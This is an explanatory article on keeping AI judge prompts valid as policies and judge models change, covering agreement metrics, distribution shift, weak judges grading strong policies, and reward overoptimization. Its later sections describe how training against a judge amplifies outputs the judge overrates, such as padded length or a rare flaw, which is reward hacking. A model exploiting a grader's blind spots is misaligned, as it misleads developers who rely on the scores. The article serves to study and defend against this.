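# Keeping a validated AI judge prompt valid as policies and judge models change

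## What a validation result says about a judge prompt

An AI judge is a large language model that grades text written by another model. Developers use judges because they have far more text to grade than people can read. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), says expert human graders are still the gold standard for open-ended work, but experts are slow and expensive. In several cases RAND tested, a judge working from a single set of criteria matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

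The *policy* is the model that writes the text being graded. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. The *judge* is the model that grades the text. It receives each output with a *judge prompt*, which contains its instructions, the criteria and the format for its answer. The criteria often form a *rubric*, a list that the judge checks one item at a time. *Human labels* are the verdicts people give on the same outputs, preferably using the same criteria.

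*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix. They grade one-line explanations of why a viewer might like a title, for instance that it resembles a holiday romance the viewer has watched. The judge prompt has a fixed message describing the task, with a slot for one criterion. A second message supplies the explanation and some facts about the titles. The judge returns "pass" or "fail" and a reason. Other judges pick the better of two outputs, and a team can validate those in much the same way, with "prefers the first" in place of "pass".

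### Three uses for a judge

In reinforcement learning the policy writes several outputs for a prompt, each output earns a number called a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kind of output more likely. A program can work out the reward for a sum or a piece of code. For medical advice or an essay, developers often turn to a judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out the usual arithmetic. Each request comes with a rubric of *K* criteria, and criterion *k* has a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*. The judge receives the request, the response and one criterion, and returns a verdict *z<sub>k</sub>*, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. The reward *R* is the weight of the criteria that the response met, divided by *W*, the sum of the positive weights:

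$$R=\frac{w_1z_1+w_2z_2+\cdots+w_Kz_K}{W}$$

If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets only the first and last should earn 4/6, or about 0.67. The formula uses only the weights and the judge's verdicts, so if the judge wrongly returns "true" on the middle criterion, the response earns 1 in training, the same reward as a perfect response.

A judge can also label preference pairs, which are examples of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this procedure for two Japanese-English models. The developers sampled four responses to each prompt and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score them using a judge prompt for either helpfulness, from 1 to 10, or safety, from 1 to 5. The top-scoring response became the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. For helpfulness, they kept a pair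 only if the best score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. That left a total of 154,561 helpfulness and safety pairs for the smaller model, which they then trained to favour the chosen responses. Because the judge grades the responses before this training begins, any mistakes it makes are already in the dataset.

The remaining uses are evaluation, where the verdicts add up to a score for the policy, and gating, where each verdict decides what happens to one output. Netflix uses its judges as a gate. The system sends a failed explanation back to the generating model with the judge's reason, and drops it after three unsuccessful retries. During the company's online experiments, the judges handled hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far more than human raters could check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, compares code-based, model-based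 and human graders, and lists calibration against human graders as a requirement for model-based graders.

### One validation run

That calibration starts with a sample of outputs. The Netflix team had roughly 900 explanations when its online experiments began. Some came from the generating system, writing experts made others with known faults, and a language model produced more that were close to the line between pass and fail. About 54% of the set were failures, a much higher share than the system normally generates, because the team wanted enough failures to measure how many the judge would catch. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, drew 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five ways of framing the request.

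People then label the sample, and it is important that they use the same criteria as the judge. At Netflix, the human raters' guidelines also supply the first draft of the judges' rubrics, and raters write down a reason for every failure. For *SciIntBench*, three annotators independently applied the rubric the judges had used, and the majority decision became the reference label. Three of the 1,000 responses were failed generations, which left 997.

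The last step is to run the judge on the same outputs and count the matches. In *SciIntBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of the 997 responses, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 91.5% of the 973 for which it returned a usable verdict. A team that used some of its labels to improve the judge prompt should count matches on labels it held out, as Kong and colleagues did, because a prompt tends to score well on the examples it was tuned on.

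A single percentage hides which mistakes the judge made. Suppose people label 100 outputs good and 100 bad, and the judge has the error rates that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use as their running example:

| | Humans: good | Humans: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Judge: fail | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

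*Agreement* is the share of all outputs on which the judge and humans match, (90 + 70)/200 or 80%. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, 90/100 or 0.9. *Specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails, 70/100 or 0.7. Some papers call sensitivity the true positive rate and specificity the true negative rate. The judge passes 120 of the 200 outputs, so using its pass rate as a quality score would suggest that 60% are good when only 50% are.

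Suppose the same judge grades 190 good outputs and 10 bad ones. It passes 171 of the good outputs and fails 7 of the bad, which makes 178 matches out of 200. Agreement has risen from 80% to 89%, although the judge has not improved. A judge that passed everything would reach 95% agreement on this sample without catching any bad outputs.

A judge can agree with human labels 97% of the time in a validation run that gives almost no information about its specificity, the share of bad outputs it rejects. Specificity matters most when the judge is used as a gate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) studied whether language models write sound code for predicting risk in areas such as child welfare. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge, among other things, whether a response's explanation accurately described its code. On a sample of 105 responses from newer models, the judge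 passed every explanation, while an author found three inaccurate. The judge therefore matched the author on 102 of 105, with perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Three bad cases are too few to show that the judge is very bad at spotting them, since a judge that catches half of all bad outputs would still miss three in a row one time in eight.

### What the result is evidence about

A validation result is evidence about a combination of five things: the judge model and its version, the judge prompt, the input prompts, the policy's outputs and the human labellers. The phrase "validated judge prompt" leaves out all of these except the prompt itself.

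The judge model belongs on the list because the same instructions can produce different verdicts in a different model. Zhang and Coston give their judge's exact identifier and kept both the judge and the final rubric fixed for everything they scored. In the training of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese open-weight model, the judge can't stay fixed, because the policy itself judges tasks that are hard to verify and its developers train it in both roles together. A validation result from the start of such a run applies to an earlier version of the judge, which training has since changed.

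The judge prompt includes small matters of format. Zhang and colleagues compared a prompt that requests a written critique and then a verdict with one that requests them in the opposite order. Putting the verdict first raised the share of good responses that the judge passed and lowered the share of bad ones that it caught. (Their reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so this is agreement with those models and only indirectly with people.)

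A validation result also depends on the input prompts. The agreement figures of around 91% in *SciIntBench* are averages over five framings, and agreement was lowest for the framing labelled "covert", both between judges and humans and among the humans. A team whose users mostly wrote covert requests could expect lower agreement than the average. For outputs, Kong and colleagues state that their metrics describe a benchmark they deliberately balanced and made difficult, and do not give the rate of defects in live traffic.

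A validation result also depends on the human labellers, which is easy to forget because their verdicts look like the truth. Lee and colleagues treat them as the truth in their mathematics, assuming that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. In practice the labels may come from one author, as in the study of risk prediction, or from the majority of a panel. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, notes in its review of earlier work that agreement between judges and humans varies with the task and the raters' expertise. The same review describes two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel, so a judge's consistency with itself cannot replace human labels.

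A validation result is useful only if something carries over from the validation sample to new outputs. Lee and colleagues assume that Pr(*Ẑ* | *Z*), the chance of each judge verdict *Ẑ* given the human label *Z*, is the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. Under this assumption, the proportion of good outputs can change, as it did between the two worked examples above, while sensitivity stays at 0.9 and specificity at 0.7. They defend the assumption by arguing that teams normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets of outputs.

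That seems reasonable, but it covers only two of the five parts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style may also sway a verdict, and they discuss a version of the assumption that accounts for such factors. Suppose the judge had a specificity of 0.7 on short answers with obvious errors, and the policy now writes long, fluent answers with subtle ones. The judge and its prompt haven't changed, but there is no particular reason to expect its specificity to still be 0.7. That depends largely on whether the new bad outputs are bad in the same ways as the old ones, and we can't tell that from the old labels.

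Agreement measures how often a judge's verdicts are right, but accuracy alone also seems to be a poor guide when choosing a judge for training. Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate judgments do not always produce better models. They compared true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the 0-to-10 format was less accurate in all four settings they examined, yet models trained on it did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. This is probably because the training method samples eight responses to a prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. True-or-false verdicts produce more ties, and the method can't learn which of two tied responses is better. The result needs some caution because another language model did the final grading.

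### What can change after validation

The Netflix judges stayed within the company's limits throughout a five-week online test. Kong and colleagues still warn that "today's agreement says little about tomorrow's", because the catalogue, the recommendation algorithms and the audience all keep changing. Four kinds of change can put a judge outside the combination that people checked.

The outputs may change while the judge stays the same. A new policy, or a new group of users with different requests, can produce text unlike anything in the validation sample, and the judge's error rates on that text are unknown.

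If developers train the policy against the judge, training favours whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it overrates. Long enough training can lead to reward overoptimization, in which the judge's scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls.

The judge changes when a provider replaces the model version or an engineer rewrites a line of the judge prompt, and it can then give the same output a different verdict.

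Finally, the human standard may change because of revised guidelines or new raters. A judge whose verdicts stay the same will then begin to disagree with the people it is supposed to match.

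## How agreement changes when the outputs change

A validated judge's agreement with human labels can fall when a new policy or new users change the outputs, even if the team has kept the judge's model and prompt the same and never trained a policy on its scores. The new outputs may include more of the kinds of cases the judge already often got wrong, or the judge may make more mistakes on the same kinds of cases as before. Both lower the overall agreement rate, so the team can't distinguish them from that rate alone.

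### More hard cases

Take a judge that picks the better of two responses. When one response is clearly better, the judge makes the same choice as people 95% of the time. When the two are close, it does so 65% of the time. If 80% of the validation pairs are clear and 20% are close, agreement is

$$0.8\times 95\%+0.2\times 65\%=89\%$$

Now suppose the team moves to a better policy that seldom writes a really bad response, so that only 30% of the pairs are clear:

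$$0.3\times 95\%+0.7\times 65\%=74\%$$

Overall agreement has dropped by 15 points, although the judge's rate on each kind of pair has not changed. A team that had recorded the two rates separately could have predicted the 74% from the new mix of pairs.

A judge can be much more accurate when the responses it compares differ more in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 compare pairs of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. GPT-5 had given both responses in each pair the same score when it rated them separately. When it compared them directly, it picked the better response in 66.3% of pairs with a small difference in quality and 94.1% of pairs with a large one. The better response was the one with the higher stored quality score, and no new human votes were collected.

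The mix can also change because the team starts using the judge for a different purpose. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole set, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts draw weak responses from every model, and scoring all of them low raises the overall correlation but doesn't help in choosing among four responses to one prompt. When Landesberg used the scores to make that choice, the improvement over random picking was 21% of what perfect choices would have achieved.

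A judge's average accuracy can be high mostly because many of the cases are easy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges used reference answers to mark 600 responses to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. They averaged 96.5% accuracy, or about 21 errors each. All 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 of the responses, and the study treated that verdict as the truth, so all the errors fall on the other 171, where average accuracy works out to about 88%. This comparison is partly circular, because judges are bound to look worse on items where they disagree with each other, and a mistake shared by all 60 would be counted as correct.

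### More mistakes on cases of the same kind

The two causes can be separated with a little algebra. Let *m<sub>k</sub>* be the share of cases of kind *k*, and *a<sub>k</sub>* the judge's agreement with humans on that kind. Overall agreement *A* is the sum of *m<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub>* over all kinds. Writing 0 for the validation sample and 1 for the new outputs, the change in agreement is

$$A_1-A_0=\sum_k (m_{1k}-m_{0k})\,a_{0k}+\sum_k m_{1k}\,(a_{1k}-a_{0k})$$

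The sum on the left is the effect of the new mix, and the sum on the right is the effect of new error rates. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same split for predictive models in general and calls the two parts covariate shift and outcome shift. In the example above, the new mix accounts for the whole 15-point drop. If agreement on close pairs also fell from 65% to 55%, the new error rate would lower overall agreement by another 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, to 67%.

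*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes an earlier method with a separate term for cases that were rare or missing in the original data. An analysis of judge agreement needs this term too. If no response in the validation sample cited a source and the new policy cites one in every paragraph, there is no old agreement rate to put into the formula. The split also depends on how finely a team sorts its cases. An apparent rise in the error rate on "close pairs" could come from a larger share of *very* close pairs.

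Even on the same problems, though, a judge's error rate can differ greatly between policies. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge solutions written by the same 15 models, without showing the judges the correct answers. To compare policies fairly, they measured specificity only on problems where every policy had produced at least one wrong solution. On maths problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Sensitivity varied far less, rising slightly with stronger policies.

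The reason seems to be that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Weak models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well but reaches the wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors, it found fewer of them as the policies got stronger. GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over the small Qwen2.5-7B also shrank as the policies improved. The models and percentages are now old, but the pattern also held for reasoning models and under different judge prompts.

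Harder problems instead lowered sensitivity and had no consistent effect on specificity. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so when a judge got a hard problem wrong, it often rejected a correct solution. A better policy thus mostly lowers a judge's specificity, while harder requests mostly lower its sensitivity. Either change undermines Lee and colleagues' assumption that both rates carry over to new outputs.

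Overall agreement may not reveal that a judge has become worse at catching wrong answers. Suppose the old policy gets 50 of 100 answers right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.68. Agreement is 79%, and 16 wrong answers get through. The new policy gets 80 right, and on its answers the judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.17. Agreement rises to 83%, but about 17 wrong answers get through, roughly as many as before, even though the policy is much better.

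### Judges trained on older models' responses

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran the most direct test of what happens when the policies move on and the judge does not. Their judges read a question and two responses and pick the better response. They treat the input as a combination of two distributions, *Q* for the questions and *R* for the responses:

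$$\mathcal{X}=\mathcal{Q}\times\mathcal{R}\times\mathcal{R}$$

This lets them change the responses while holding the questions fixed, or the other way round.

The responses came from nine open-weight models. On single attempts at problems from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, four weak models were correct 17% to 26% of the time and five strong ones, mostly newer, 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so that a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The weak and strong sets used the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain differences in the results.

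The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and the larger Mistral-24B, none of which judged its own responses. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a judge to imitate correct sample judgments, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer a correct judgment to an incorrect one, and the third method combines the two. A pair of responses counted as correctly judged only if the judge chose the correct response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

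Write Acc<sub>strong</sub>(*J*<sub>weak</sub>) for the accuracy on strong models' responses of a judge trained on weak models' responses, and so on. The main measures are

$$\text{FutureProof}=\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})-\text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage}=\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})-\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

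$$\text{BackCompatibility}=\text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}})-\text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

FutureProof is what an old judge gains or loses when it moves to newer responses. RefreshAdvantage is the gain on those newer responses from retraining the judge on responses like them. BackCompatibility shows whether the retrained judge can still do the old job. Ministral-8B, trained with the combined recipe, had these scores on DeepScaleR questions it had not seen in training:

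| | Weak models' responses | Strong models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on weak responses | 56.72% | 53.26% |
| Judge trained on strong responses | 58.82% | 60.86% |

Its FutureProof is −3.46 points, its RefreshAdvantage 7.60 and its BackCompatibility 2.10.

All nine combinations of model and recipe did worse on the strong models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining always helped, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with SFT alone gaining the least. (The 7.6 is attributed to Mistral-24B in the paper's text but listed under Ministral-8B in its table of scores.) BackCompatibility ranged from −3.3 to 2.1, so a retrained judge could usually replace the old one with little loss. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that depends more on knowledge, the judges also lost accuracy on the strong models' responses, but never more than 1.8 points.

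Updating an old judge helped less than the paper's summary suggests. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on weak responses and trained them further on strong ones. This narrowed the gap between weak and strong responses for all three models. But on unseen questions, Mistral-24B's accuracy on strong responses rose only from 65.4% to 66.1%, compared with 69.7% for a judge trained on strong responses from the start, and Ministral-8B didn't improve.

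New questions could lower a judge's score more than new responses could. Mistral-24B, trained on strong responses with the combined recipe, scored 81.3% on new responses to questions from its training set and 71.1% on new responses to new questions.

These judges were fine-tuned and scored against answers that a program can verify, so the results apply to prompted judges only by analogy. The closest thing a prompted judge has to a training set that can go out of date is the sample of old outputs on which the team refined the prompt and measured agreement. A few prompt revisions probably fit a judge to that sample less closely than thousands of training steps fit one to its training set. Human labels for an essay or a piece of advice also can't be checked against a verified answer.

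The same table does contain a small test of prompting alone. Before any fine-tuning, the three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses than on weak ones for unseen DeepScaleR questions. Out-of-date training can't explain that gap. But these models were poor judges, scoring 28% to 38% on the strong responses, where guessing would score 25%.

### Prompted judges on newer models

Zhang and Coston provide better evidence. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge risk-prediction code and first compared its verdicts with an author's labels on responses from earlier models, including Opus 4.8 itself. They then repeated the check with the same judge and rubric on 105 responses from five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

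Besides agreement they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 points for every model. For earlier models, the table below gives agreement pooled across four validation groups and the range of kappas across those groups.

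| What the judge assessed | Agreement, earlier models | Agreement, newer models | Kappa, earlier models | Kappa, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code predicts the right outcome | 250/250 (100%) | 104/105 (99%) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Whether the explanation fits the code | 245/251 (98%) | 102/105 (97%) | 0.84–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Whether the response mentions that past decisions affected the data | 234/252 (93%) | 95/105 (90%) | 0.81–0.89 | 0.53 |
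| Whether the response claims to predict the right outcome | 240/250 (96%) | 92/105 (88%) | 0.82–1.00 | 0.76 |

Agreement on code barely declined. For explanations, agreement also barely changed, but kappa fell to zero because the judge passed every explanation in this sample and only three were inaccurate. The mix of cases caused that drop, so it is weak evidence that the judge got worse.

The last row is more worrying, because agreement fell by 8 points on whether a response asserted, hedged or disclaimed that it predicted the intended outcome. Perhaps newer models qualify their claims in ways that are harder to sort into the three categories, but the study doesn't test this. The samples were small, a single author supplied the labels, and the earlier and newer samples covered the three application areas in different proportions. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 after Zhang and Coston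 had collected their validation responses from Sonnet 5, so they switched to the new model and labelled 21 more responses. The judge agreed with the author on 16 of them for the measure in the last row.

Agreement doesn't always vary this much from policy to policy. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how completely models recall obscure knowledge, three graduate annotators checked a GPT-5.6-Sol judge on responses from four frontier models. Agreement ranged from 90.1% to 93.4%, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88, and the judge ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did. The four models were close in ability, though. By the human labels, they gave complete answers 35% to 44% of the time, a much narrower range than Zhou and colleagues covered.

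Changing the whole task can change which judges perform best. *Reliability without Validity* ran its 21 judges on three benchmarks, and some moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. The best judge for a team's old outputs may therefore be mediocre on its new ones. Safety judges are an especially bad case. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that they lose much of their accuracy on outputs produced under attack.

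### When the policy is better than the judge

Teams often keep a judge for longer than a policy, so sooner or later the judge may be the weaker model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out what this means for measuring the policy's quality. Let *b* be the share of the policy's outputs that are truly good, *p* the judge's sensitivity and *q* its specificity. Then

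$$\text{agreement}=bp+(1-b)q$$

$$\text{bias}=(1-q)(1-b)-(1-p)b$$

where bias is the judge's pass rate minus the true share of good outputs. All three quantities can differ from policy to policy. An agreement of 90% is compatible with a pass rate 10 points too high for one policy and 10 points too low for another, so without further assumptions it guarantees the right order only for policies more than 20 points apart.

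A judge that is weaker than the policies it grades can rank them in the wrong order. As an extreme case, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a policy wrong whenever their answers differ. Policy A gets those 80 right plus 5 of the others, so its true score is 85. On the remaining 15 it makes the same mistakes as the judge, which passes them, so its judged score is 95. Policy B gets the 80 right plus 15 of the others, so its true score is 95, but the judge marks those 15 wrong and scores it 85. The judge grades 80% of answers correctly for both policies. Real models don't improve this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B's answers to grade ten leading models on a knowledge test, the ranking was still badly out of order.

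A team can correct the bias with human labels. One method, called prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score on a large set of outputs, then uses a small labelled set to estimate how far that average is off. How much labelling the judge saves depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts, *n* human labels are worth at most

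$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that *ρ*² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement is at least 50% but no higher than *b*, which is their way of saying that the judge is no better at its job than the policy is at its own. A hundred human labels plus such a judge are then worth at most 200 labels, however many outputs the judge grades.

The limit of two is a best case. For the judge in the worked examples on validation, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, *ρ*² is 0.375 when half the outputs are good. Combining 100 labels with the judge's verdicts then gives an estimate as precise as one from up to 160 labels alone. When 95% of the outputs are good, agreement is higher, but *ρ*² drops to about 0.15 and the equivalent is at most 118 labels. In tests on a knowledge benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found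 savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B.

The limit loosens if judging is much easier than the task itself. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, using it could make each human label worth up to four. Checking whether a summary mentions a drug's side effects may well be much easier than writing the summary. If so, a judge can stay useful for policies that write far better summaries than the judge could.

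## Why training against the judge makes its errors matter more

Training on the judge's scores changes the outputs in whatever direction raises those scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and training reinforces it either way. A new policy or a new group of users also changes the outputs, but the judge's mistakes don't drive that change.

### Choosing high scores also chooses errors

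Write the judge's score *S* for an output as its true quality *Q* plus the judge's error *E*:

$$S=Q+E$$

Suppose the judge's errors average zero over ordinary outputs. They cancel out if a team picks outputs at random, but not if it picks the highest scorers, because a large positive error is one way to get a high score.

This happens even when outputs don't compete with each other. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) considers one proposed change that makes a system worse by an amount *e*. The measurement error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *e*. If a team keeps the change only when it measures as an improvement, the error averages 1.53*e* in the cases it keeps, so the harmful change looks like an average gain of 0.53*e*. A judge used as a pass/fail gate favors outputs it overrates in the same way.

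Best-of-*n* sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a judge. The policy writes *n* outputs and the team keeps the one with the highest score. Let *Q* and *E* be independent and normal, with means of zero and standard deviations *σ<sub>Q</sub>* and *σ<sub>E</sub>*. Let *κ<sub>n</sub>* be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. The winner's expected quality and error are

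$$\text{quality}=\kappa_n\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}},\qquad \text{error}=\kappa_n\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

With both standard deviations set to 1, this gives:

| Outputs to choose from | Judge's score | True quality | Judge's error | Quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

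The judge overrates the winner more and more, but quality also keeps rising, by half a point for every point gained in score. More generally, the team gets a fraction *ρ* of the improvement a perfect judge would give, where *ρ* is the correlation between score and quality (0.71 here). In Landesberg's best-of-four experiment, the correlation was 0.27 and selection achieved 21% of the possible improvement, fairly close to the 27% this rule predicts.

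Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in a related setting, where the error comes from a small test set rather than a judge. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on the test set. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on held-out questions with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256.

### Two ways for quality to fall

If all the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, selecting more strongly on its scores would always raise true quality, though by less than the scores suggest. When true quality falls instead, some of the errors must be dependent or non-normal.

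One possibility is that the judge makes very large errors too often. Such errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but in a heavy-tailed distribution the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, so an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. With light-tailed errors, that average can rise without limit.

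As a crude example, suppose a judge measures quality perfectly, except that it gives one output in 1,000 a score of 20 regardless of quality. Average quality rises from 1.74 with best-of-16 to 2.27 with best-of-100, then falls to 1.19 with best-of-1,000, because 63% of the time at least one of the 1,000 outputs has the false score. With best-of-5,000, the average is 0.02, so almost none of the gain remains.

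This may be a smaller worry for prompted judges than for other reward sources, because judges usually return a bounded score, such as pass or fail, a mark out of 10 or a share of a rubric's weight. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. The two reward models they tested also looked mostly light-tailed. But a judge with a bounded scale can still give a bad output full marks.

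The judge may instead overrate some feature that the policy can produce at will. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as its example. Suppose a judge gives one point per 100 words. The policy's ordinary answers run from 100 to 400 words, and over that range the score equals the answer's quality, so the judge looks perfect. Beyond 400 words, each extra 100 words lowers quality by half a point. If training pushes the policy to 1,000 words, its answers score 10 but have a quality of 1. Labeling more of the ordinary answers would not have exposed the problem, because none of them is longer than 400 words.

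### A rare flaw that training makes common

A validation sample can also include the flaw and still give a reassuring result. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of ordinary outputs but always passes one kind of bad output, which makes up 0.5% of the total. Agreement is

$$0.995\times 90\%+0.005\times 0\%=89.6\%$$

A sample of 200 outputs contains one of these on average, and 37% of the time it contains none. Now suppose training raises that kind to 60% of outputs:

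$$0.4\times 90\%+0.6\times 0\%=36\%$$

As in the earlier example with close pairs, only the mix has changed, but this time the judge's own mistake caused the change.

Suppose half the ordinary outputs are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. In each round, the developers train the policy to reproduce the outputs that passed, so the share of each kind grows or shrinks in proportion to its pass rate.

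| Rounds of training | Judge's pass rate | Truly good outputs | Flawed kind | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 2% | 88% |
| 20 | 91% | 92% | 8% | 83% |
| 40 | 94% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 48 | 96% | 39% | 61% | 35% |

At first, training mostly replaces bad ordinary outputs with good ones, and quality rises quickly. Once nearly all the ordinary outputs are good, the judge passes them 90% of the time but passes the flawed kind 100% of the time, so the flawed kind slowly replaces them. The judge's pass rate rises throughout, so a team watching only that number would think quality was still improving.

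In real training, the policy may rarely sample the flaw or may not learn to reproduce it reliably, and the flaw can then gradually disappear instead.

### How far training can go before quality drops

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured true quality against the distance between the trained policy and the policy it started from. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *π*(*y*) is the chance that the trained policy writes output *y*, and *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the same for the starting policy, then

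$$\text{KL}=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy favours outputs that used to be rare. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. Best-of-*n* has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 nats for *n* = 4 and 1.84 for *n* = 16. Raising the flawed kind of output from 0.5% to 60% of the total, and scaling the rest down in proportion, gives a KL divergence of 2.5 nats, about the same as best-of-32. A disastrous change can therefore involve a fairly small KL divergence.

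Human labels were too expensive for this experiment, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons between outputs to give each output a score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward *R*, measured from the starting policy, followed

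$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where RL is reinforcement learning, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted separately for each method. Under best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β*−1</sup> and is back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. (The second formula can't hold very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

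Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller *β*. They attribute the *β* terms mainly to failures like the word-count example, in which training leads the policy to produce outputs unlike those the proxy learned to score. They also warn against comparing methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar rise in the proxy's score.

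The work is four years old and studied trained reward models from the GPT-3 era, so its constants are not a reliable guide for a prompted judge. The general shape has held up in other settings, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

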